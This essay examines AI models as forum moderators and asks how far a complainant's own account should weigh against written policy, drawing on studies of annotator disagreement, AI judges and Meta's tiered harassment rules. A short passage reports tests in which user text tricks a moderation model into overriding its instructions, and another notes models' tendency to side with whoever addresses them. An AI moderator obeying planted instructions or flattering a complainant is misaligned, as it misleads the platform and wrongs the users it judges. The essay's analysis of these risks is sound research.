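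Five people with a research background in language processing checked 200 of the texts without seeing these labels. Their majority verdict matched the formula 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. On average, two of them agreed with each other only 70%, 71% and 83% of the time. These figures are lower partly because an "uncertain" answer paired with a definite label counted as a disagreement between two people, whereas uncertain answers were left out of the comparison with the formula. The sample also contained an unusually large share of difficult texts.

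So the labels are reasonable, but the test was not quite fair to the models. The annotators received guidelines with examples and reasons, while the models received only a few sentences. At least one model labelled the comment about Somalis, or a similar one, as safe, and each such answer counted as a miss. But the prompt asked about endorsing "sensitive behaviours", and a careful reader might well conclude that opposing immigration, however hostile the tone, isn't one. Some of the three quarters that Gemini missed may be defensible readings of a vague policy. The failure to distinguish intent from instructions is harder to excuse, and it persisted when the researchers made the formulas stricter or more lenient.

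The Grandma post would presumably score close to zero on every relevant feature. Its correct label would then be "safe" under all three policies, and a model that recognised the mockery would be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their features omit the target's identity and the surrounding conversation.

### Many clauses at once

A real policy has many clauses, and a moderator usually has to apply them together. In one of its internal tests, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model chose the right label under every policy. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller on 43.6%. The company's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 43.2%.

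These figures sound worse than they are, because a model has to be right about every policy at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were seven and a model was right about each 90% of the time, independently, it would be right about all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. The ordinary gpt-oss models, from which OpenAI made the safeguard versions, scored about 32%, so training them specifically to apply policies raised the score by 11 to 14 percentage points.

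A long policy may also change how a model reads each clause. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged 500 conversations, mostly between people and chatbots, rather than posts on a platform. The researchers simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, then asked each model about one rule at a time and then about the whole set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

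The models' verdicts on individual rules changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. The share of conversations in which the verdict on the whole set contradicted the separate verdicts rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise may come from false alarms adding up across the separate questions. If a model raised a false alarm on 2% of questions, asking about all 57 rules separately would lead it to find a violation in about 68% of innocent conversations. Since there are no official correct verdicts to compare against, the experiment can't determine whether the models are too lenient with the whole set or too strict with single rules. In either case, their verdicts on the same text and rule depend on what else is in the prompt.

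Requiring the models to write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict made three of the models more consistent, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and two less consistent, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

If the target reports the Grandma post under the health clause, the forum's software might show the model only that clause. If a routine scan finds the same post, the model might see the whole policy and be more likely to allow it. Her complaint would then have some influence by limiting which rules the model sees, even before it read her account.

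### Policies clear enough to test

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model not to rely on its general sense of harm. Both lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model, and Dave Willner drafted Facebook's early rules. In the training data, the same post appears under several policies that require opposite labels. One hate-speech policy might forbid slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A model that relies on what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the labels wrong, so it must use the text of the policy to succeed. The resulting model, also called CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and returns a 0 or a 1 without giving reasons.

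Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policies that it had not seen in training. They report F1, which is high only if both precision (the share of flagged posts that violate the policy) and recall (the share of violating posts that are flagged) are high. CoPE scored 91% on hate speech and 90% on toxicity, against 87% and 75% for GPT-4o, and the two tied on self-harm at 88%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest. The result for harassment is more relevant to the forum. CoPE scored only 73% there, its lowest figure, and GPT-4o scored 30%. Every post that GPT-4o flagged as harassment was a violation, but it flagged only 17% of the violations. The researchers could not tell whether the scores were low because of the data or because harassment is inherently difficult.

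The team restricted the policies used to obtain these scores. They reworded each policy with an LLM's help, labelled posts under both wordings with an automated tool, and examined the posts whose labels differed. They then revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They also avoided criteria that would require a moderator to infer an author's intentions or check whether a claim was true.

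"Do not mock another member's health" would probably not survive this process, because whether something is mockery depends largely on intention. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that the threshold may be useful because it forces policy writers to spell out what they mean, and they are surely right about many clauses. But the threshold also means that CoPE earned its high scores on policies from which the writers had already removed much of what people contest. The scores are good evidence that a model can follow something like the forum's list, but little evidence of how it would apply the standard.

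### Models as judges

Legal scholars have tested models on looser norms, using court cases rather than posts. Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that Spamann and Kloehn (*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, 2016) had run with about thirty US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The portrayal was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges more than the precedent did. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the portrayal, much as law students had done in the same experiment. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press report, over 90% of GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent.

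*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by the chatbot Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes how the two then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Their second experiment compared a rule with a standard. It repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), in which 61 federal judges decided a lawsuit over a car accident. Each judge imagined sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the case. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies, while South Dakota has a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship"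 to the case. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no effect of sympathy. In *Law matters less than we thought* (2023), they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, contrasts GPT-5 with human judges who were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

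"Without error" here means only that the models never departed from the expected answer. Under a standard, a judge who departs from that answer may be using the discretion that the standard grants. Posner doesn't regard the models' record as a recommendation, and pointed out in the lecture that nobody wants law students as judges.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found the same rigidity on a larger scale, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. By contrast, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models, like people,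 responded to both a rule's text and its purpose. The findings may be compatible, since applying a rule involves considering its purpose but not sympathy for a litigant.

This suggests that moderation on the forum would depend heavily on the instruction in the prompt. A model told to apply "Do not mock another member's health" would probably treat the target's humiliation as irrelevant, while a model told to do right by her might overlook the rule. An instruction to weigh her account against the text would require a balance that these models rarely achieved.

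The experiments are a poor guide in other ways. The judges had the relevant facts in their files, but the Grandma post leaves them out. The experiments were designed so that sympathy was irrelevant, while the target's account mixes an appeal for sympathy with facts that bear directly on the clause. She also addresses the moderator directly, and language models have a known tendency to side with whoever is addressing them.

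Perfect consistency does not show that a question has a right answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a test in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and money can compensate the other party. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades. In the basic version of the scenario, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A forum that used only GPT-5 would get the same answer every time and might easily mistake it for a settled one.

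### Is accuracy the right measure?

Huang argues that researchers should judge moderators by their legitimacy, meaning whether users have good reason to accept their power, rather than by their accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and the hardest cases have none that everyone accepts. Of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024, 26 had dissenting opinions. A high accuracy score can also hide who suffers from the mistakes. Even a system that is right 99.99% of the time would be worrying if its few errors fell mostly on one minority. In easy cases, legitimacy requires decisions that are accurate, fast and transparent, while in hard cases it requires good reasons and a real opportunity for users to take part.

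He says a case can be hard because its facts or context are complex, because the rule is vague, because several rules conflict, or because a rule's text contradicts its purpose. The Grandma post is hard because its facts or context are complex and, under the standard, perhaps also because the rule is vague.

Much of this is persuasive, and the low agreement among annotators supports it. But some of Huang's hard cases, like some contested harms, are hard only because a fact is missing. One of his examples is "William is such a Cheesehead", which an American might take as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and a Dutch reader as an old slur. If a moderator knows who was talking to whom, or has the target's facts about the map joke, and still gets the case wrong, it has made an ordinary error.

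Huang's proposal also depends on how accurately LLMs separate easy cases from hard ones. If a model classes the Grandma post as easy, the target gets a quick answer without the reasons or participation that hard cases are supposed to receive, so somebody has to measure how often that happens. A model can also invent the reasons it writes. Posner raised the same doubt about AI judges, whose stated reasons may not be what drives their decisions.

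A forum can also test fidelity even where people disagree about the correct label. It could give the model the Grandma post twice, first with records of the target's illness and then with records showing that she chose the nickname and often gets lost in the menus. People will disagree about what counts as mockery, but hardly anyone would call the second version worse than the first. Under the list, the model should permit both. If it also treats both versions alike under the standard, and does so across many such pairs, it isn't using the facts that the standard makes relevant.

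### Can a prompt govern a community?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to policy-as-prompt no matter how accurate it becomes. Their technical objection is that the forum's policy is only one layer of the model's instructions, and the company that made the model has written others that take priority. The model will therefore follow the policy only if those instructions don't interfere. Lower-priority text can also interfere, as when somebody hides an instruction to the model in a post.

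OpenAI's figures suggest that user-written text can override a model's instructions. In one test, a user's message tried to trick the model into producing the words "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller 51%, both somewhat worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models. The test used a chat setting, for which OpenAI doesn't recommend these models. But the text an LLM moderator reviews is written by people who care about the verdict, and adding the complainant's account to the prompt gives one more such person a chance to influence it. A forum can at least measure and reduce this risk.

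Volunteer forum moderators argue about borderline posts, learn from those arguments what members find funny or cruel, and revise the rules accordingly. Another part of the objection is that they lose this way of learning if a model decides. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their rules to suit what a model can apply, and perhaps to keep the prompt secret so that nobody can game it. A model learns from past language, so it may misread a nickname whose meaning changed last week.

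Little of this began with LLMs. Facebook had already adapted its rules to the thousands of reviewers who had to apply them. A small forum never had to do that, so with an LLM moderator it would give up something the large platforms lost long ago. How much it would lose is unclear, because Neumann and colleagues argue from earlier research and don't compare communities with and without an LLM moderator. Volunteers who no longer have to remove spam might also have more time to debate how to moderate jokes.

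Finally, they argue that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist human moderators or supplement their deliberation. Discourse's system worked like this. The forum's owners could also take responsibility by naming someone who can reverse the model's decisions. A person could read the target's account in every contested case if there were 200 reports a month, but with a million reports a day, a model will very likely have to choose which accounts a person reads.

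## The argument for deferring to the person affected

Whoever reads the target's account, whether a volunteer or a model, has to decide how far to believe it. People who say that moderators should listen to the person affected may have either of two arguments in mind. The modest argument treats her account as evidence:

1. The target knows facts that the post does not show.
2. Some of those facts bear on whether the post breaks the policy.
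3. The moderator cannot easily get them elsewhere.
4. Therefore, the moderator should give her account weight as evidence.

The strong argument adds a premise and reaches a much bolder conclusion:

5. The target judges better than the moderator whether something is harm.
6. Therefore, her verdict should settle the matter.

### What the target knows

The first premise is hard to deny, because posts can distress people for reasons that nobody could guess from the posts themselves. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed people about distressing content. One had such a severe phobia of centipedes that they threw their phone and broke it when they saw a picture of one. Another, a military veteran with post-traumatic stress, could not bear political posts of any kind because he had once been ordered to stand by during an attack on civilians.

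But neither fact is relevant to any likely policy, so these cases meet the first premise but not the second. The veteran's distress is real, but the political post breaks no rule. The target's memory illness does matter under the forum's health standard, though not under its list of banned words.

Where a policy leaves room for context, the context can change the decision in either direction. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate short statements about eight groups, first alone and then between two comments that GPT-4o had written. The comments tended to shift ratings from benign to toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to benign for statements about the other five groups. Because a model invented the comments, the experiment can't show how often real context matters, but it does show that surrounding text can change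 how readers judge the same sentence.

The target doesn't know everything that matters, either. She knows that she is ill, but she can only guess whether the author of the Grandma post knew, and he can hardly have meant to mock an illness he didn't know about. He knows whether he had heard of her illness, but if he had, he has an obvious reason to deny it.

The third premise is true of some facts and false of others. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 moderation professionals, who wanted decisions to be both consistent and sensitive to context. Commercial moderators have little chance of achieving this, because they review hundreds of items a day and decide each in seconds. An LLM moderator can read a long thread almost instantly, so if the forum puts the eleven earlier posts in the prompt, the target only has to supply facts that aren't in them, such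 as her illness. Usually, nobody can check the facts that only she can supply.

### How much her word is worth

The modest argument also has the unstated premise that a target would be less likely to give her account of a post if it were untrue. If every target gave the same account of every post, the moderator would learn nothing from reading one. Some complaints are deliberately false, but even an honest target can misread a post and give an untrue account.

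Suppose the moderator, judging by the words alone, thinks there is a 20% chance that the map joke is about the target's memory. Suppose also that 90% of people in her position would complain in these terms if the joke were about their memory, and 30% would misread it and complain if it weren't. Out of 1,000 such posts, 200 are about memory and lead to 180 complaints, while the other 800 lead to 240. Her complaint therefore raises the probability from 20% to 43% (180 out of 420), which is a large increase, but the innocent reading is still slightly more likely.

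Now the moderator opens the earlier posts and finds jokes about forgotten names and lost keys. If such jokes turn up in 80% of the cases where the complainant is right and in 10% of those where she has misread the post, 144 of the 180 justified complaints remain and 24 of the 240 mistaken ones. The probability that she is right is now 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why an account may be very valuable even if it can't settle the case, since the moderator learns from it what to look for.

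A moderator can give a complainant's account too little weight. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls this testimonial injustice when the cause is prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is innocent.

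The target of the Grandma post could easily suffer this kind of injustice. She reports eleven earlier posts and mentions a memory illness in the same message. A moderator might conclude that she has lost count, or that a confused older woman has misunderstood a joke. The forum's records would show whether her count is right, but nobody will check them if the moderator has already dismissed her.

Fricker's remedy is for the hearer to notice the prejudice and correct for it, giving the speaker as much credibility as she would have had without it. The hearer may still be far from certain that she is right. The person who wrote the post deserves the same fairness, for example if the moderator distrusts him because his English is clumsy. Testimonial injustice is therefore a good reason to take the complainant's account seriously, but not a reason to let her decide the case.

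Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, where someone struggles to understand or explain her experience because her society has no shared concept for it. Women whose bosses harassed them had this difficulty before the term "sexual harassment" existed. The target on the forum is complaining about a dozen small jokes that are together worse than any one of them. If the reporting form offers only "insult", "threat" and "spam", she faces a much milder version of the same problem. A box for her own words would help, and so would a clause about repetition in the rules.

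### Does experience make her a better judge of harm?

The best support for the fifth premise comes from standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their position in society. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) traces this view to Marxism and the women's liberation movement. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò takes three claims from a reference work and disputes none of them: knowledge is socially situated, marginalised people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research should reflect this.

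Personal experience may help a complainant answer some moderation questions more than others. A woman who has lived with a memory illness for years has probably heard many jokes about it, and may recognise one that other readers miss. It is much less clear that her experience helps her decide whether a forum should remove jokes of that severity or only warn the people who post them.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, apply a similar idea to offensive text. They argue that members of a group that a statement might harm are typically well suited to judge whether it is harmful, because they would be the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. They cite research on gang-related posts in which experts who knew how the community used language made better-informed judgements than annotators without that background.

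Experience is a reason to expect a target's judgment to be accurate, whereas being affected is a reason to give her a hearing and consider the harm to her. Being affected doesn't make her judgment more accurate, and it may make it less so. Enock, Margetts and Bright tested how people report abuse when their own side is the target in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025). In their first experiment, 316 American Democrats and Republicans read 48 comments, half of them abusive and half mildly critical, and flagged any that they would normally report. Everyone saw the same wording, except that the comments were about Democrats for some participants and Republicans for others. Over five experiments, which also covered vaccination, climate change and abortion, participants were between 17% and 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side.

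These participants were bystanders reading about large political groups, so the percentages don't apply to someone reporting an insult to herself. They also flagged only about half of the abusive comments, so oversensitivity was hardly the main problem. But the experiments show that people can sincerely judge the same words differently depending on whom they hurt, and the target of a personal insult has even more at stake.

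Even if the target judges harm better than the moderator, her verdict shouldn't necessarily settle the matter. A footballer may know better than the referee whether an opponent kicked him, but the referee still decides whether to award a free kick. The author of the post also has an interest in the decision and can reasonably want someone other than his accuser to make it.

### Táíwò's case against deference

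Táíwò objects that people often apply standpoint epistemology by deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the relevant group. A journalist once offered him her notes for an article because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and, like her, had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind, so he lacked the experience that would have been a reason to defer to him.

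He thinks this happens often, because people who reach positions of influence tend to be the more fortunate members of their groups. Complaints may have a similar problem, since writing a clear report takes time, confidence and fluency, and the members who have plenty of these may be quite unlike those who suffer most and leave without complaining.

Táíwò also does not think that suffering reliably teaches people anything. He calls it "partial, short-sighted, and self-absorbed", and borrows the philosopher Briana Toole's point that a person's social position only puts her in a position to know, and that she gains the insight itself through deliberate effort. Deference also lets the people who defer avoid responsibility, and places a burden on the injured that everyone ought to share. If the target's verdict alone removed the Grandma post, the decision would be hers, and the post's author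 would know to blame her.

Most of Táíwò's criticism applies to people who speak for a group, and the target of a post needn't claim to speak for anyone. She knows about the earlier posts because she was their target, not because she is typical of people with a memory illness. His criticism therefore seriously weakens an argument based on her identity, but weakens one based on her history with the posts' author much less. He also concedes that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others present.

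His alternative fits the modest argument fairly well. Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, and within a month residents were complaining about the colour and smell of their tap water. State officials insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. The residents worked with scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and proved the report fraudulent. They were right and had noticed the problem first, but they won because other people could check their observations.

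### Who sees harm in a post

Researchers can test whether people with a certain identity or history judge contested harm differently from other people, but they can't easily test whether targets judge it more accurately, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare against. In the studies below, people rated posts about groups or strangers rather than about themselves, so the results are evidence of how experience affects judgement in general, and only indirectly of how targets judge their own cases.

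*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of the early studies. The researchers recruited 17,280 Americans, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The researchers estimated how much each of a rater's traits changed the odds of that person calling a random comment toxic, holding the other traits constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column of the table converts the odds into percentages for an imaginary comment that 20% of the comparison group would call toxic.

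| Trait of the rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Chance of "toxic", if 20% in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Past target of toxic content | Never a target | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not witnessed it | 0.78 | 16% |

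People who have been targets see more harm, as a supporter of the strong argument would expect. But people who have watched others being targeted see less, and very religious people see more than any other group in the table. If seeing more harm were a sign of good judgement, the forum should defer first to its very religious members. Kumar and colleagues suggest that past targets may feel for others in the same position and that witnesses may have grown desensitised. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that one group is right. The participants said whether they had been targets only after rating the comments, and the rating may have influenced their answers.

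*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, averaging 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Racist beliefs had a much stronger relationship with the ratings. Participants who scored higher on a scale of those beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. That correlation accounts for about 26% of the variation in ratings, while a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between two equally large groups accounts for about 2%. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts between them, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of offensiveness.

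This is good evidence for part of the fifth premise. Some people fail to see harm because of prejudice, and a moderator could share that prejudice. But people's beliefs best predicted this failure, and a complainant's identity is a poor guide to what they believe.

Suvarna and colleagues compared groups more directly by recruiting 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about the eight groups. Each post went to three members of the group it mentioned and three outsiders. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. When they differed, outsiders more often called the post toxic, especially if it was about women, LGBTQ+ people or Jews, although they tended to miss harm in posts about Asians. Deferring to the group would therefore have left more posts up overall.

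The 27.5% figure probably exaggerates how much the groups differ, because each panel had only three people. Suppose 30% of a group would call a post toxic. Two panels of three drawn at random from that group would reach different majority verdicts about 34% of the time.

Much of the disagreement is about severity. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in *HateXplain*, a dataset in which several annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neither. Of 950 disputed posts in a separate test set, 42.6% had annotators divided only between "hateful" and "offensive", so they agreed that something was wrong with the post but not on how bad it was. A target can say how badly a post hurt her, but it is up to the policy's writers to explain where it draws the line between offence and hate.

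### Why a group average does not vouch for one person

Ratings of offensiveness vary far more within demographic groups than between them. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. No single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text, and in two of the datasets the maximum was below 3%. Even for the most informative trait, ratings varied about fifteen times as much within groups as between them. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

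Yet studies like Kumar and colleagues' do find differences between groups, and Wang and colleagues explain why both results can be true. They divide a person's judgement of a post into three parts:

Her judgement = how people in general see the post + how her group differs + how she differs from her group.

When researchers average the judgements of *n* members of a group, the individual differences largely cancel out. If those differences are independent and have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*, so averaging over 100 people reduces the variance to a hundredth. Averaging doesn't shrink the difference between groups, so a large survey can detect a small difference between groups that is a poor guide to any one member's judgement.

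Suppose 40% of a group and 30% of outsiders find a certain post harmful. A survey of 1,000 people from each would detect the difference almost every time. But if the two groups are the same size, membership accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, and the best guess about any one member is still that she doesn't find the post harmful.

Even a small share of the variation can matter for policy. With two equally large groups, 6.2% of the variation would correspond to a gap of about 25 percentage points, such as 37% against 62%. A platform that consulted only one of those groups before writing its rules would be making a serious mistake. Group averages are useful for deciding what a policy should be. Fleisig and colleagues improved predictions of a target group's average rating by 22%, which could help with that, but they warn against treating any group as a monolith.

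Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets, including part of Kumar and colleagues'. Their statistical model allows for some people giving higher ratings to everything. With that allowed for, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself in two of the datasets. In the sample from Kumar and colleagues' data, only two traits had a clear effect in all three subsets they analysed: whether the person was happy to see the comment and whether she thought it should be removed. Both are nearly the same as finding the comment objectionable. The method is cautious and can miss small effects, but it did find combinations that mattered. For example, women may react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution. The effect of an identity seems to depend heavily on the particular words.

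A more basic limitation for the forum is that the average helps predict whether a person with a memory illness would object to the map joke, but the target has already objected. If a survey found that 40% of people with such illnesses agreed with her, that still wouldn't show what the author meant. She might also be right even if nearly everyone surveyed disagreed, because she has read the eleven earlier posts and they haven't.

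### When both people belong to the group

Suppose the forum has a social thread for gay members, and one of them opens it each week by greeting everyone with an anti-gay slur. Many gay people have reclaimed the word and use it among themselves as a sign of friendship or pride. Another gay member reports the greeting. Years ago, men beat him up while shouting that word, and he finds it degrading no matter who says it. The forum's policy forbids degrading other members.

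The modest argument is fairly easy to apply here. The complainant tells the moderator a fact it could not have known, and his distress is believable. The moderator can also learn from the author and the thread that the greeting is an old custom and that most people greeted this way enjoy it.

The strong argument gives no clear answer here. If the moderator defers to gay members because of their experience, the two men have equal authority but disagree. If it defers to the people the post targets, it has to consider everyone in the thread, and most of them don't object. It could let any single objection prevail, but then the most sensitive member of a group would decide how all the others may talk to each other. That might be the right rule for some communities, but a forum couldn't justify it by the objector's knowledge, because he knows no more about the word than his friends do.

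Such disagreements seem to be common. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The study covered three slurs, aimed at gay people, Black people and women, with 100 posts for each. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average across all questions was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the slur aimed at women. The annotators saw only the text, so missing facts may explain part of the disagreement. But when they were told to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, and asked whether a moderation system should report the post, agreement was still only between 0.17 and 0.20.

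The researchers recruited a small sample through networks for people who work in AI, so it can't show how common each opinion is. It does show that people who share an identity and much of their background can disagree about the word. It was also unclear who belonged to the group. One trans interviewee regarded the anti-gay slur as belonging mainly to gay men who aren't trans, and so didn't see it as a word to reclaim.

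Removal also does harm. One interviewee wondered how far to trust a single person's judgment that a word is harmful, and whether sparing that person was worth harming the people who use it. Chance and colleagues also compared scores from Perspective, an older automated classifier that rates text for abuse from 0 to 1, with the share of annotators who wanted a post reported. For posts containing the anti-Black slur, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators imagined a non-Black author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. A moderator that removes every disputed use of a reclaimed slur would silence many of the people the rule against slurs is meant to protect.

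In the forum's case, the moderator should probably leave the greeting up and offer the complainant a way to hide it. The decision should change if the complainant has asked the author not to call him by that word and the author has replied by using it on him again, by name. The author is then singling out a man who has told him that it hurts, so "degrading" is a fair description. The different decision rests on what happened between the two men, since their identities haven't changed.

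### The Grandma post again

The target of the Grandma post makes factual claims, describes an effect and gives a verdict, and the two arguments apply differently to each.

Her claim to be ill meets all three premises of the modest argument, so the moderator should treat it as probably true. Her claim about the number of earlier posts doesn't, because the moderator can count them on the forum. To judge whether the author knew about her illness, the moderator should find where she mentioned it on the forum and check whether he replied.

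The strong argument is most convincing about the posts' effect. Unless the moderator has a specific reason for doubt, it should accept that the posts humiliate her. But the health clause forbids mockery, not humiliation, and she could be mistaken about the cause of her humiliation, because eleven cruel posts might have left her unable to read the twelfth as anything but cruel.

Her verdict deserves attention mainly because of the explanation behind it. A moderator that sees only an old woman and a map may not think of memory until she points out that people with her illness get lost. The moderator can then check her explanation against the earlier posts and their dates. If the posts began the week after she told the forum about her diagnosis, her reading becomes much more likely. If they began a year before she told anyone she was ill, the author was probably joking about something else.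 She could make the same sincere report in either case, so a moderator that simply deferred to her verdict could not tell the two cases apart.

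## Policies that act only when the target reports

A forum can avoid choosing between the text of its policy and the target's wishes by adopting a self-report requirement, which writes her report into the rule. A moderator that follows such a rule to the letter has to find out whether she has complained. The rule has two conditions:

Violation = the post is of a kind that the clause forbids, and the target has reported it.

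The moderator takes the target's word on whether she objects and still judges for itself what the post means.

### Meta's tiers and X's clause

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads has four tiers of protection. The table gives examples from the text as of November 2026.

| Tier | Whom it protects | Examples of what it forbids | Must the target report? |
|---|---|---|---|
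| 1 | Everyone | Calls for someone's suicide; mocking a medical condition | No |
| 2 | Minors, private adults, people with limited fame | Claims about sexual activity; harassing pranks | No |
| 3, first list | Private minors, private adults, minors who are involuntary public figures | Targeted cursing; claims about gender identity; negative claims about ability | Only private adults |
| 3, second list | The same people | Unwanted manipulated imagery; neutral or positive physical descriptions; claims about ability that aren't negative | Yes |
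| 4 | Private minors | Allegations of crime | No |

Public figures include state and national officials, people with more than a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. Tier 3 does not protect adult public figures, even if they report a post themselves.

The target's report matters much more in the second list of Tier 3 than in the first. Most people would recognise targeted cursing, which is on the first list, as hostile, and a private adult's report only confirms that she minds. But nobody else would see anything wrong with a remark that a woman is tall, which falls under the second list, so Meta's decision to forbid it depends almost entirely on her report. This looks like a narrower version of Facebook's old practice, which Hoffman described, of removing most posts that private individuals reported as unwelcome and about them.

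Meta's rules would give the target of the Grandma post two ways to get it removed. Mocking a medical condition is a Tier 1 violation, so she wouldn't have to report it herself, but a moderator that doesn't know about her illness can't recognize the mockery. The post also suggests that she can't find her way around, which is plausibly a negative claim about her ability. Under Tier 3, she could get it removed by reporting it herself, without having to prove her illness, and nobody would have to decide whether the joke was about her memory.

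In 2018 Twitter, now X, banned targeted misgendering (deliberately referring to someone as a gender they don't identify with) and deadnaming (using a transgender person's former name). It dropped the ban in April 2023. In early 2024 it added a clause on prior names and pronouns to its abuse policy. X would make posts that broke this rule less visible, rather than remove them, and would act only after hearing from the target. It soon narrowed the clause to cases where local law requires action. A moderator applying the narrower clause needs to know who reported the post and which country's law applies.

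### The bathroom video

The Oversight Board's decision on the gender identity videos shows how much can depend on who reports. In a 2024 Facebook video with about 43,000 views, a woman confronts a transgender woman in the women's bathroom of an American university and asks why she is using it. The transgender woman answers that she is a trans girl and wants to be safe there too. The caption calls her a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and questions why anyone puts up with "this".

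Nine users reported a video of a woman to Meta for hate speech and for bullying and harassment. Meta left it up, and one of the nine appealed to the Oversight Board. The woman had not reported the video. Meta told the Board that its rule against claims about gender identity covers misgendering, and that it would have found a violation if she had reported the video herself. The Board agreed unanimously that her report was necessary. She was an adult and not a public figure, so without her report the members had no reason to assess whether the video broke that rule.

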